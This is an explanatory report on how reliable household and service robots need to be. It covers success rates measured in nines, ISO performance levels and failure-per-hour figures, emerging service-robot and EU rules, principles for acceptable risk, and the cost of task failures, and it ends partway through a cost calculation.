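# How reliable service robots must be around people, and what it costs to remove their rare failures

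## What does it mean to say that a robot is 99.9% reliable?

A service robot does useful work for people outside industrial production, such as vacuuming a living room, carrying laundry through a hospital or bringing plates to a table. *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, Jurkat and colleagues, 2025) classes a service robot as professional if it needs a trained operator, and as consumer if anyone must be able to set it up and use it safely without training. Manufacturers sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots and almost 250,000 professional ones in 2025, according to a survey of 238 suppliers that the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association, summarised in *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026).

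Most household robots do one job, such as cleaning floors. A general-purpose robot is meant to do many kinds of tasks in many places, including places that nobody has prepared for it. The closest product is the full-size humanoid, which sold about 7,000 units in 2025. IFR adds that most humanoids in use still do specialised work, often with a person steering them remotely.

General-purpose robots increasingly run on a learned controller, a trained neural network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Research papers call it a policy. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, contrasts it with the older modular design, in which one program estimates where an object is, another plans a path to it and a third follows the path. When a modular robot misses a cup, an engineer can check which program went wrong. A learned controller has fewer intermediate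 results to check, so its failures are harder to trace.

Engineers count reliability in nines. A 90% success rate is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three, so each additional nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. (As a formula, the number of nines is minus the base-10 logarithm of the failure rate.) The count is useful because percentages can make a less reliable machine look almost as good as a more reliable one. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points to the success rate, but it removes nine out of every ten failures.

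A fleet of 10,000 household robots, each doing 100 tasks in a 10-hour working day, would attempt one million tasks and run for 100,000 robot-hours a day. At 99.9% task success, 1,000 tasks would fail every day, or one per robot every ten days on average. Each robot would average one failure a day at 99% success and one every 100 days at 99.99%.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who has sold robots at scale through several companies, treats 99.9% reliability as the mark of a mature product. His third law in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics* is that a technology needs ten or more years of steady improvement after the laboratory demonstration to deliver "99.9% of the time", and another ten years for each further nine. This is a rule of thumb from one long career, and it doesn't define what counts as a "time".

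### Per movement, per task, per hour or per day

Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines *reliability* in a 2015 entry as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given interval and under given conditions. According to a note in the entry, the interval may be measured in hours, operating cycles or distance, and the units "should always be clearly stated".

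Suppose that each robot in the fleet makes ten movements a minute, the pace that Bajracharya, Borders and colleagues (2024) at Toyota Research Institute assumed in a reliability calculation in *Demonstrating Mobile Manipulation in the Wild*. Each robot then makes 60 movements per task and 6,000 per day. Every entry in the table's third column describes the same robot, which fails once in ten days. The last column shows how many failures the fleet would have if "99.9%" referred to each unit in turn.

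| Unit | Units per robot per day | Success rate of a robot that fails once in ten days | Fleet failures per day at 99.9% per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | 6,000 | 99.998% | 60,000 |
| Task | 100 | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| Hour | 10 | 99% | 100 |
| Working day | 1 | 90% | 10 |

So a salesman could truthfully call this robot either 90% or 99.998% reliable. Two robots both labeled "99.9% reliable" could differ by a factor of 6,000 in how often they fail.

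Field reports show the same effect on a smaller scale. In *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025), the robots walked without human steering for more than 80% of the distance and for 90% of the time on the same missions.

### Under which conditions, and failing at what

The team behind the Toyota Research Institute study was unusually open about its definitions. They gave a two-armed robot on wheels a random list of 20 products, out of about 1,000, to fetch in a real grocery store. They ran six field tests over 18 months, each for four hours a night on five consecutive nights, and did not change the hardware or software during a test. By the sixth test, the robot completed 35.7% of its runs.

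Those runs took place after closing time, with no shoppers in the aisles and no change in daylight. The team also excluded fresh produce, refrigerated goods, glass and anything over 4.5 kg. The robot still did much worse than in the team's mock store. Bajracharya and colleagues blame this partly on customers who leave products at odd angles and on shelves that keep changing, and partly on themselves, because they always had the mock store at hand and had unconsciously tuned the robot to it. A reliability figure from a laboratory is therefore a poor guide to how a robot will perform in a kitchen. Brooks makes a similar complaint about demonstrations in general, where graduate students help the robot through the task and viewers aren't told how many takes the video needed.

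The study counted a run as "completed" if the robot drove to all 20 items, tried to pick each one and returned to its starting point, even if its basket was empty. The robot retrieved 28.9% of the listed items, though products missing from the shelves lowered that figure somewhat. A run counted as failed if an operator made an emergency stop or the robot had an unrecoverable fault. These definitions suit engineers who want to know whether the machine keeps going. A customer would want the groceries, and would count a run as a task failure whenever the robot did not reach its stated goal without human help. From here on, this report uses "task failure" in that stricter sense.

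### Four measures that can disagree

Task success is the share of attempts that reach the goal without help. It does not measure how long the robot took or what happened when it failed.

The time between interventions measures how often a person, on site or remote, must help the robot. The company Tommoro Robotics argues in *Habilis-β* (2026) that single-trial success is not enough to judge a robot for real use, because testers carefully reset the scene before every attempt, while in service small errors accumulate from one task to the next. In the company's own one-hour test, its humanoid succeeded at 82.7% of its logistics tasks but needed help about 26 times, or once every 137 seconds.

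One controller can have a much higher success rate than another but run only a little longer between interventions. *Habilis-β* reports that, in simulation, its own controller had a success rate of 78.5% and ran for 39 seconds between interventions, while a rival, π0.5, had a success rate of 47.8% and ran for 30 seconds. The better controller finished almost five times as many tasks per hour, so it had many more chances to get stuck.

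Interventions also differ in how much human time they take. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) compares two rules for when a practising robot should stop and call a person, and logs human time separately from robot time. Under the worse rule, the robot needed help twice as often per success (0.29 times against 0.14), but human time per success rose more than fourfold, from 2.3 to 10.4 seconds. The experiment covers only 51 minutes of robot time, so the exact ratios are not very reliable. Still, the success rates alone (79% against 66%) would not have shown the difference in human time.

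Uptime, which engineers also call availability, is the share of scheduled time in which the robot is ready to work. A high figure is easy to get if the robot does little. Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues (2016), in *The STRANDS Project*, put service robots into offices and a care home and measured how long each ran before an unrecoverable failure or an unplanned visit from an expert. Because a robot that does nothing can easily run for a long time, they also measured the share of its permitted hours that each robot spent on tasks. In 2014 the longest runs at the two sites were nearly the same, at about seven days, but the care-home robot was busy for 39% of its permitted time and the office robot for 18%. The team acknowledges that neither measure shows how well the robots did their tasks.

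The fourth measure, abbreviated PFHd, is the average probability per hour of a dangerous failure in a safety function. A safety function is a part of the control system whose only job is to prevent a given harm, for example by stopping the arm when a person comes near. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the safety function unable to do its job, but injury follows only if the function is needed at that time. The standard ISO 13849-1 uses PFHd to sort safety functions into five performance levels, a to e. The probability is measured per hour because a person may step in front of the robot at any moment, whatever task it is doing.

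Suppose one safety function in each robot fails dangerously once in a million hours. The fleet runs 100,000 robot-hours a day, so one of its 10,000 households would have such a failure every ten days. At three nines, every household would have a failed task that often.

A high score for usefulness doesn't guarantee a high score for safety, or vice versa. A robot that freezes at every unfamiliar object may be perfectly safe but useless. A robot that puts away 999 dishes out of 1,000 is still useful after the sensor that should detect people fails, so nobody in the house will notice the failure until someone reaches across the robot's arm.

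A low PFHd covers only the harms that someone designed a safety function to prevent. Brooks describes hospital delivery robots that fail to get out of the way in an emergency and block nurses pushing a critically ill patient. A robot can do this even if all its safety functions work.

### How small failure rates add up

If each action succeeds with probability *p* and failures are independent, then *n* actions in a row all succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. Bajracharya and colleagues give the example of a robot that performs ten actions a minute, each with a 99% chance of success. It performs 600 actions in an hour, so its chance of getting through the hour without a failure is 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.2%.

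For a robot to have a 99% chance of completing an hour of 600 actions without a failure, each action must succeed with a probability equal to the 600th root of 0.99, or about 99.998%. That is one failure in roughly 60,000 actions instead of one in 100, or nearly three more nines. When a chain's failure rate is small, it roughly equals the failure rate of one step times the number of steps, so a chain ten times as long has one fewer nine of reliability.

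This also means that the grocery store robot could get almost every action right and still succeed in only 35.7% of its runs. At 99% reliability per action, its success rate would have fallen below that figure after 103 actions, and a shopping run could last 30 minutes. If such a run takes 300 actions, a 35.7% success rate implies that about one action in 290 caused a run to fail.

According to the Toyota team, motion planning researchers try to shorten paths and speed up computation, and often accept success rates of 90 to 95%. At 95%, ten plans in a row all succeed only about 60% of the time.

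Multiplying the scores of separate parts can still overestimate a robot's reliability, because some failures arise only when the parts work together. The store robot had one program that mapped obstacles and another that planned motions around them, and both passed their own tests. In the complete robot, slight errors in the estimated position of the arms sometimes caused the mapping program to record part of the robot as an obstacle, and the planner then could not find a motion around it.

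The formula's other weak point is that it assumes failures are independent. Suppose half the robots in a fleet never fail, and the other half fail at 2% of their actions because of a badly mounted camera. The average success rate is still 99% per action, but about half the robots get through the hour without a failure, compared with 0.2% if every robot failed at the same rate. The people who own the faulty robots see twice the average number of failures.

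### What a retry is worth

A robot can sometimes recover from a failed step, so *Physical AI* adds two probabilities to the formula. The robot detects a failed step with probability *d*, and one recovery attempt then succeeds with probability *r*. This raises the chance of getting past a step from *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*)·*d*·*r*. In the monograph's example, a task of 50 steps at 98% each succeeds 36% of the time without recovery. With *d* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.8, the effective success rate per step rises to 99.44%, and the whole task succeeds about 76% of the time. Halving each step's failure rate to 1%, with no recovery, would raise the task's success rate to only 61%.

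Applied to the hour of 600 actions at 99%, the same recovery skills raise the chance of success from 0.2% to about 19%, which is a large gain but still poor performance. The benefit of more retries depends on how reliably the robot detects its failures. If it detected every failure, and each retry had an independent 99% chance of success, two retries per action would be enough for a 99.9% chance of success over the hour. If it misses one failure in ten, no number of retries can raise that chance above 55%, because the robot does not retry actions whose failure it has missed.

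The assumption of an independent second chance is doubtful too. Hawes and colleagues recorded the STRANDS robots' recovery attempts in 2015. When a robot could find no valid path, it waited and tried again, backed up, or asked a passer-by for help, and 707 of 1,700 attempts succeeded. When stuck on carpet, it sent a higher speed command to the motors, which worked in 16 of 263 attempts. One failure could lead to several attempts, so these figures are not the shares of failures that the robots eventually overcame. They do show that the chance of recovery depends heavily on the cause. A second try helps when something has changed in between, such as a person walking out of the way, but a robot stuck on carpet faces the same obstacle again. Recoveries that relied on a passer-by were also interventions, so they would not count as the robot's successes under a strict measure of task success.

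Retries also take time, which the formula leaves out. In *Practice Is Not Free*, even under the better of the two rules, the robot spent 27% of its execution time on attempts that failed. Some steps can't be retried. A robot can pick up a dropped sock in a few seconds, but it can't undo breaking a glass. It is worse to retry a step that succeeded without the robot recording it. *Physical AI* gives the example of a laboratory robot that restarts after losing the confirmation of a transfer, repeats the command and doubles the dose.

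## How often may a robot near people fail dangerously, and who decides?

No robot safety standard states how many people a household robot may injure in a year. The standards give a method for setting a target for each safety function, and the manufacturer usually applies it. The target depends on a series of judgements, starting with a list of the ways the robot could hurt someone.

### From a hazard to a number

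The method comes from ISO 13849-1, an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard for control systems. One hazard on the household robot's list, for example, is that its arm could pin somebody's hand against the counter while it puts away dishes. A safety function could prevent this by stopping the arm when a person comes close.

The manufacturer has to describe each such function in detail. DGUV's *Fourth Edition of EN ISO 13849-1*, a guide from the German accident insurers to the 2023 edition, lists what the description must contain, including the event that triggers the function, the reaction, the safe state the reaction must bring about (for most machines, standing still without power) and the required performance level.

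SICK's *Determination of Required Performance Level (PLr)* sets out three questions the manufacturer answers to find that level. Would the injury be slight (normally reversible) or serious (normally irreversible or fatal)? Are people exposed to the hazard seldom or briefly, or often or for long periods? Could a person avoid the harm under some conditions, or hardly ever? The manufacturer follows the answers through a branching diagram, the risk graph, to one of the five levels. A set of online notes on the standard, *ISO 13849-1:2023*, presents the graph as a table.

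| Injury | Exposure | Avoiding harm | Required level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Seldom | Possible | a |
| Slight | Seldom | Scarcely possible | b |
| Slight | Frequent | Possible | b |
| Slight | Frequent | Scarcely possible | c |
| Serious | Seldom | Possible | c |
| Serious | Seldom | Scarcely possible | d |
| Serious | Frequent | Possible | d |
| Serious | Frequent | Scarcely possible | e |

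People use a kitchen every day, so they are frequently exposed to the arm. If the arm is strong enough to crush fingers, the injury is serious. The required level is then d for an adult, who might pull their hand away in time, and e for a toddler, who probably wouldn't. If the arm can do no more than bruise, the required level drops to b for the adult and c for the toddler. According to the online notes, an assessor may move a borderline case by one level, with a written justification.

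Each level corresponds to a range of PFHd (dangerous failures per hour). The ranges below come from Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)*. The last column applies them to the household fleet's 100,000 robot-hours a day.

| Level | PFHd | How often the fleet loses one such safety function |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 10 times a day |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Once every 1 to 3 days |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Once every 3 to 10 days |
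| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Once every 10 to 100 days |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | Once every 100 to 1,000 days |

The permitted failure rate changes tenfold depending on whether a person could dodge the arm. Two careful assessors could easily disagree about this, especially for a robot sold to households they will never see.

Engineers calculate PFHd from component failure data, because proving PL d by testing alone would take millions of failure-free hours. Suppose a chain of a sensor, a processor and a switch fails dangerously once in 100 years on average. That is once in 876,000 hours, or a PFHd of about 1.14 × 10⁻⁶, which is only PL c. ISO 13849-1 does not let engineers claim an average longer than 100 years for a single chain of this kind, so to reach PL d they usually add a second chain that can stop the robot by itself, or automatic tests that catch faults in the first.

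### Why PL d is not an injury rate

The standard defines a performance level as a grade of the ability of parts of a control system "to perform a safety function under foreseeable conditions", as quoted by IDEC, a maker of safety switches. The definition does not mention injuries. When a safety function fails, whether anyone is hurt depends on how long the failure lasts and what people do in the meantime.

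At the upper limit of PL d, the fleet would lose a given safety function about 36 times a year. Suppose a person reaches into each robot's path once a day, one unprotected reach in ten causes an injury, and a check every morning finds any fault from the day before. On average, half of the faults would then lead to one unprotected reach before the check, causing about two injuries a year across the fleet. Without the check, each fault would last until someone was hurt, and the same PL d function would lead to about 36 injuries a year.

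The figure also covers only one safety function. A robot with ten independent safety functions, all at the upper limit of PL d, would lose one of them ten times as often, so the fleet would have such a failure every day. The risk still looks small to a single owner, because one robot running 3,650 hours a year at 10⁻⁶ failures per hour would lose a given function about once in 270 years.

### What the industrial standard asks

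The most recent published robot standard is ISO 10218, revised in February 2025. It applies to factories, but it shows which levels experts consider adequate when people work close to a robot arm. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of ISO's robotics committee, the previous edition required all safety-related control functions to meet PL d and category 3, a design in which no single fault disables the safety function. The new edition has largely dropped this rule and gives each function a default level.

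| Safety function | What it does | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Stops all hazardous machine functions | c |
| Protective stop | Stops the hazardous functions that a protective device guards against | d |
| Reduced speed | Keeps the speed at or below a set limit of no more than 250 mm per second | d |

The emergency stop probably has the lowest level of the three because it depends on a person seeing the danger and pressing a button, so it can only back up the functions that work automatically. A protective stop has to work even when nobody has noticed the danger.

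The manufacturer can accept a default or replace it with the result of a fuller risk assessment, which requires more paperwork. The standard has a separate class for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard. PL b is usually enough for these robots, for the same reason that a weaker arm lowered the requirement in the kitchen example.

A limit of 250 mm per second would be tolerable for some housework. The household robot is assumed to make ten movements a minute, so each can take six seconds, enough time for an arm to travel 1.5 metres at that speed. The limit would be a much bigger drawback when the robot has to carry something across the house, since people walk about five times as fast.

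### How hard may a robot touch someone?

Stopping whenever a person comes near is not always practical, particularly in a small kitchen, so ISO 10218-2 allows three other ways for robots and people to work together. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops as the distance to a person shrinks. In hand-guided control, a person leads the arm. In power and force limiting, the robot may sometimes touch people, but the force of the contact is limited.

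IBF Solutions explains that the limits depend on the type of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps a body part, such as a hand, that cannot move away. In transient contact, it pushes a body part that can. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification whose content is now in ISO 10218-2, allowed 140 newtons on a clamped hand (roughly the weight of a 14 kg load) and only 65 newtons on the face. For most body parts other than the head, it allowed twice as much force in transient contact.

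Limits apply to pressure as well as force, because the same force does more damage on a smaller area. A push of 100 newtons through a padded surface of 20 square centimetres produces 5 newtons per square centimetre. The same push through the prongs of a fork, with a total area of perhaps 0.1 square centimetres, produces 1,000. Pressure is therefore the limit that matters for sharp tools and workpieces, while force usually matters for large, padded surfaces such as the robot's arm.

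Collision limits are harder to apply to a general-purpose robot. In a factory, engineers know which gripper a robot will use and which part it will hold, so they can measure the pressure of a collision before anyone works beside it. A household robot may hold a sponge in one task and a bread knife in the next. Even if its arm stays within the same force limit, a collision with the knife could be far worse.

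The pressure limits in the 2016 specification also rested on measurements of when healthy adult volunteers began to feel pain, so they are of little use for judging what is safe for a toddler or a frail person whose skin tears easily. ISO's committee for service robots refers to older standards on approach speeds and body measurements in its draft standard, but notes in a footnote that manufacturers must consider whether the data fit the intended users, "especially for elderly people and children".

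### The standards for service robots are still in progress

That draft is ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a revision of the 2014 standard ISO 13482. It covers stationary, mobile and wearable robots in personal and professional service. It excludes toys, flying robots, medical devices, robots faster than 20 km/h, and cleaning robots and lawn mowers that have their own standards. A robot is covered if at least one of its intended uses is in scope, so a general-purpose robot that also vacuums would still fall under the revision. The scope is mainly limited to human safety, so it does not include failures that only damage objects, such as breaking plates.

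Annex C of the draft contains 17 pages of performance requirements for safety functions. The annex is normative, so manufacturers who claim to follow the standard must apply it. The default levels in ISO 10218-2 are in an informative annex, which only offers guidance. The draft bases the required level on the severity of harm, its probability and the possibility of avoiding it, and includes a worked example in another annex. Where the draft differs from a general standard such as ISO 13849-1, the draft takes precedence, because ISO's rules give priority to standards for a particular kind of machine.

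ISO registered the revision as a final draft for approval in July 2025 and still listed it as awaiting approval in June 2026. The 2014 edition remains the published standard until the revision comes out.

Cutting the power makes most machines safe, but a humanoid or other balancing robot may fall on the person the shutdown was meant to protect. ISO is writing a separate standard for these robots, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It was a committee draft in June 2026, two major stages behind the revision of ISO 13482. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea (*휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다*, 2026) that the working group aims to publish the standard in about May 2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. Novanta, a supplier with a seat in the group, describes a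 similar three-year timetable in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*.

Even then, the new standard will not cover a humanoid in a home. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and a note refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482 for household robots. In the talk *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather (2025), a standards specialist at the organisation ASTM, argued that existing standards overlook dynamic stability and untrained users. This is too harsh on the revised ISO 13482, which has clauses on instability during travel, while carrying loads and after a collision, and another on stability control. But these clauses are general, and the standard was not built around robots that fall over when they lose power.

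ISO also has a working draft of rules common to industrial and service robots, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, which notes that people of any age or ability may use service robots. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and found that standards lag behind the technology, and that most research deals with physical safety and less with standards.

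### Who checks the manufacturer's answer

ISO cannot compel anyone to follow its standards, but Franklin points out that companies do so once customers or regulators demand certification. The European Union gives manufacturers a more direct incentive. If it lists a standard in its Official Journal, machines that follow the standard are presumed to meet the legal safety requirements it covers. The EU listed both parts of ISO 10218 under the Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026.

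The Machinery Regulation replaces that Directive on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) and the Northern Ireland Assembly. Manufacturers may still assess the compliance of most machines themselves. The European Parliament lists six categories that need an outside assessor, and two of them involve machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in.

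The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a learned person detector that stops the robot's arm. Most such networks stop learning before the robot leaves the factory, but the testing company Intertek (2025) warns that the term covers much more than many technologists would assume. Under a broad reading, a manufacturer would have to bring in an outside assessor instead of assessing the detector itself. According to IBF Solutions, industry representatives asked for the AI provisions to start at least 24 months later, after the work on interpreting them is complete.

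In July 2026 the EU changed the rules for AI in machines again. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires the European Commission to add the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to the Machinery Regulation, and the new rules must apply by 2 August 2028. This spares manufacturers a second assessment under the AI Act. EUROGIP notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes, and that no standards for AI are listed under the Machinery Regulation yet.

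For an ordinary safety function on a household robot, a committee supplies the method and perhaps a default, and the manufacturer chooses the level. An outside assessor has to agree only in special cases.

### Three ways to decide how much risk is acceptable

The draft of ISO 13482 defines a hazardous force as one that "creates an unacceptable risk", but somebody still has to decide which risks are acceptable. The designers of the risk graph must have considered PL d good enough for some serious hazards, but the graph does not give an acceptable number of injuries. Other industries have tried to be more explicit about how much risk is acceptable.

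British safety law requires employers to make risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that a precaution is not reasonably practicable if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, suggested that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is intolerable for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them, and that a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, employers must still look for reasonable improvements.

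Under ALARP, a manufacturer can't stop at a fixed number when a cheap sensor would make the robot safer. But the manufacturer usually knows the costs best and has a reason to overestimate them. ALARP also gives engineers no single target to design for.

French railways have used a different rule, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. This rule is hard to apply to a household robot because it is unclear what the robot replaces. If it takes over a paid worker's job, the worker's injury rate could be the baseline. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 2.4 recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in private industry in 2023, or 12 per million hours if each person works 2,000 hours a year. The rate in nursing homes tends to be well above average, largely because lifting and moving patients strains the staff.

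At 12 injuries per million hours, the fleet would have about 440 a year. Even if every loss of a safety function at the upper limit of PL d hurt someone, that function would add only 36. PL d is less strict than this comparison suggests, for two reasons. First, a robot that takes three times as long as a person to do a job needs a rate of 4 per million hours to be as safe per job. Second, and more importantly, the official figure counts injuries to workers. A robot that washes dishes spares a person the risk of cutting a hand, but it can hurt a child who wasn't at risk before. A family might reasonably reject a robot that reduced total injuries but shifted the remaining ones to the children.

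The data are worse for unpaid housework. Hospital surveys, such as the US system that samples emergency departments, count injuries by product, including cuts from kitchen knives. They don't record how many hours people spent using each product, so they can't provide an hourly injury rate to compare with a robot's.

A fixed ceiling on added individual risk avoids the need for such a comparison. German railway engineers developed one called minimum endogenous mortality. It starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children aged about 5 to 15, which is roughly 2 in 10,000 per year. Any new technical system may add no more than a twentieth of that, or 1 death per 100,000 people per year.

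If two people live in each of the fleet's 10,000 homes, the German ceiling allows one death in the fleet every five years. The upper British limit would allow two deaths a year, and the broadly acceptable level one every 50 years. The choice of principle matters about as much as the choice between two performance levels. If each robot had one safety function that failed at the highest rate PL d allows, the fleet would stay under the German ceiling only if fewer than about one in 180 losses of that function killed somebody. At the lowest rate in PL d, fewer than one in 18 would be enough.

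A ceiling is easy to check and protects each person, including those who don't benefit from the robot. But it can be too strict, because it limits the risk a robot adds without subtracting the risk it removes. A robot that helps old people get out of bed might exceed the ceiling even if it prevents many more deadly falls than it causes. For a robot in private homes, the fairest combination is probably a ceiling on each person's risk and a requirement to reduce risk below that ceiling as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), with injury rates for human work used to check that the result is sensible. No robot standard prescribes this combination.

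### When nothing has broken

All these calculations treat danger as the result of a lost safety function. But a learned controller can also produce a harmful movement while every part of the robot works as built. Suppose the household robot takes a pot of boiling water off the stove and puts it at the edge of the table, within reach of a toddler. The arm moves slowly, touches nobody and stays within every force limit. No safety function has failed, so any resulting accident would not change any PFHd.

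The performance levels in ISO 13849-1 are based on the probability of a dangerous failure per hour (PFHd), which engineers calculate from experience of how often components wear out or break at random. The standard also has rules for developing software carefully, but it doesn't assign a probability to software errors. The levels weren't designed to measure how often a trained network makes a bad choice. A network doesn't wear out, and its errors depend on its input, so its failure rate can differ between two kitchens even if the hardware is identical. The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise when a system has no fault but still doesn't perform well enough to be safe.

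The gap grows when a learned network is part of the safety function itself. Suppose a person steps into each robot's path once an hour, and a camera system recognises the person 99.9% of the time. The fleet would have 100,000 such encounters a day and miss 100 of them. Hardware faults at the upper limit of PL d would disable the same function somewhere in the fleet once in ten days, a thousand times less often. To match that rate, the detector could miss only one person in a million. A camera gets many chances to detect someone who walks in from the hall, but it may keep missing someone who lies on the floor under a blanket. The robot could then have a low PFHd for its electronics and still often fail to detect people.

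The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 requires that wrong decisions cause no unacceptable risk, either by making decisions more reliable or by limiting what a wrong one can do. The draft revision keeps a clause of about one page on autonomous decisions and actions, with the same sequence of design, safeguards, user information and testing that it applies to hazards such as noise. Engineers can use that sequence to keep boiling water away from a robot altogether. If the robot does handle boiling water, the sequence is much harder to use for deciding how often it may put the pot in the wrong place, because decisions have no accepted equivalent of the table of PFHd ranges.

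The new EU definitions also leave open whether a learned controller is a safety component. Under Regulation 2026/1744, AI has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI intended solely for automation or convenience has none, and a controller that puts away dishes seems to fit that description. But the law also counts a part as a safety component if its "failure or malfunctioning" endangers people. A controller that drops a knife because of a software fault would probably qualify. The Commission, and eventually a court, will have to decide whether a controller malfunctions when it works as trained but puts a pot in the wrong place.

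## How often may a robot fail at its job?

No standard limits how many tasks a household robot may fail, as long as it fails safely. The limit comes from customers, who can send the robot back, and from the cost of fixing its failures.

### Does a robot have to work every time?

Brooks argues that a robot "must appear to work every time it tries a task", or its owner will start to doubt that it is any help. By "appear" he means that the owner can take success for granted. He also thinks a robot's looks raise or lower expectations. A Roomba is a flat disk, so people expect it only to clean floors. By the same reasoning, people will expect a humanoid with two hands to do most of what a person can.

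Much of the benefit of raising a robot's success rate from 99% to 99.9% may be that its owner can stop checking its work. At 99%, a robot that does 100 tasks a day fails about once a day. If each task saves the owner two minutes, the robot saves more than three hours a day, and the owner loses perhaps five minutes to the failure. But the owner doesn't know in advance which task will fail, and checking every task for ten seconds would take 17 minutes a day, more than three times as long as fixing the one failure.

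In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how one failure changes what people expect of a robot. They showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm supposed to put a disposable water bottle into a trash can. Before each video, participants bet $2 of their $10 payment on the robot or on a coin flip, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The team combined the bet and the rating into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot).

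Each participant first saw one of 11 videos: a success, one of five failures, or one of the same failures followed immediately by a success. Everyone then saw two more videos, both of successes. The table shows how the first video changed the average score.

| What the robot did first | Change if the video ended there | Change if the robot then succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle with a closed gripper | −3.40 | +0.23 |
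| Froze for 15 seconds | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker into a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Threw away a stapler | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Threw away a reusable thermos | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Put the bottle in the trash | – | +1.31 |

Participants seemed to mind clumsiness more than a wrong choice. Of those who saw a thermos go into the trash, 42% counted it as a success, although an owner would probably mind that more than finding a bottle still on the table. The differences between types of failure are uncertain, because only about 30 people saw each video and the result narrowly missed the team's threshold for strong evidence after a correction for multiple tests.

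The evidence that people forgive a robot that recovers was much clearer. The team found no significant difference between a success on the first try and a success straight after a failure. After the two further successes, 95% of all participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3. The average score was still slightly lower among those whose first video had ended in failure (3.88) than among the rest (4.58).

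These results fit Brooks's word "appear", since people thought little or no less of a robot that quickly corrected itself. But they don't show that customers would tolerate frequent failures. Anyone who thinks the robot will succeed more than half the time should bet on it, so the bets can't distinguish a 90% reliable robot from a 99.9% reliable one. Participants also saw at most one failure, on a screen, and had nothing to clean up. The owner of a 99% reliable robot would see about 30 failures a month, and Violette and colleagues doubt that trust would survive repeated failures.

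### Uptime at work

A business that puts a robot on a shift also cares how much of the shift it can work. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* proposes testing whether the robot can reliably cover a full shift with minimal interruptions. Most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, while shifts last eight to 12. McKinsey regards the battery as the main obstacle and recommends packs that workers can swap in minutes, or fast charging during breaks.

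Task failures also reduce uptime, but their effect shrinks quickly as the success rate rises. If each failure stops a household robot for five minutes, the robot loses about 8% of its time at 90% success, 0.8% at 99% and 0.08% at 99.9%. A robot that charges for one hour after every four hours of work loses 20% of its time to charging. Once success reaches 99%, a better battery would therefore increase this robot's uptime more than another tenfold cut in failures.

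Failures matter more when other people have to wait for the robot. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, the Figure 02 humanoid positioned more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 operating hours at a BMW factory, or roughly 72 an hour. At that pace, a robot with 99% success per part would fail about every 83 minutes, and one with 99.9% success about every 14 hours. If each failure stopped ten workers for five minutes, it would waste 50 minutes of labour, while the same failure in an empty kitchen might waste only five minutes of a helper's time.

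### The break-even failure rate

A robot is worth running if the labour it saves is worth more than the robot's own cost plus the cost of its failures. This gives a highest affordable failure rate:

*f* = (*L* − *R*) / (*n* × *K*)

Here *L* is the value of the labour saved per robot-hour, *R* is the cost of the robot per hour, *n* is the number of tasks per hour and *K* is the average cost of a failure.

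The household robot does ten tasks an hour. If a person would need two minutes for each and labour costs $20 an hour, the robot saves 20 minutes of labour, or $6.67, per hour. Merritt (2025), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, reports that customers can buy NEO, a household humanoid from the company 1X, for $20,000 or rent it for $499 a month with a six-month commitment. If the household robot rents for the same price and works ten hours a day, it costs $1.64 an hour, which leaves $5.03 an hour to pay for failures.

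The cost of a failure includes much more than the cost of finishing the task. The frequencies and prices below are assumptions to illustrate the calculation.

| Consequence | Share of failures | Cost each time | Average per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes of help to finish the task | All | $1.67 | $1.67 |
| Breakage and clean-up | 1 in 20 | $30 | $1.50 |
| Visit from a technician | 1 in 100 | $150 | $1.50 |
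| Serious damage, such as a flooded kitchen | 1 in 1,000 | $5,000 | $5.00 |
| Total | | | $9.67 |

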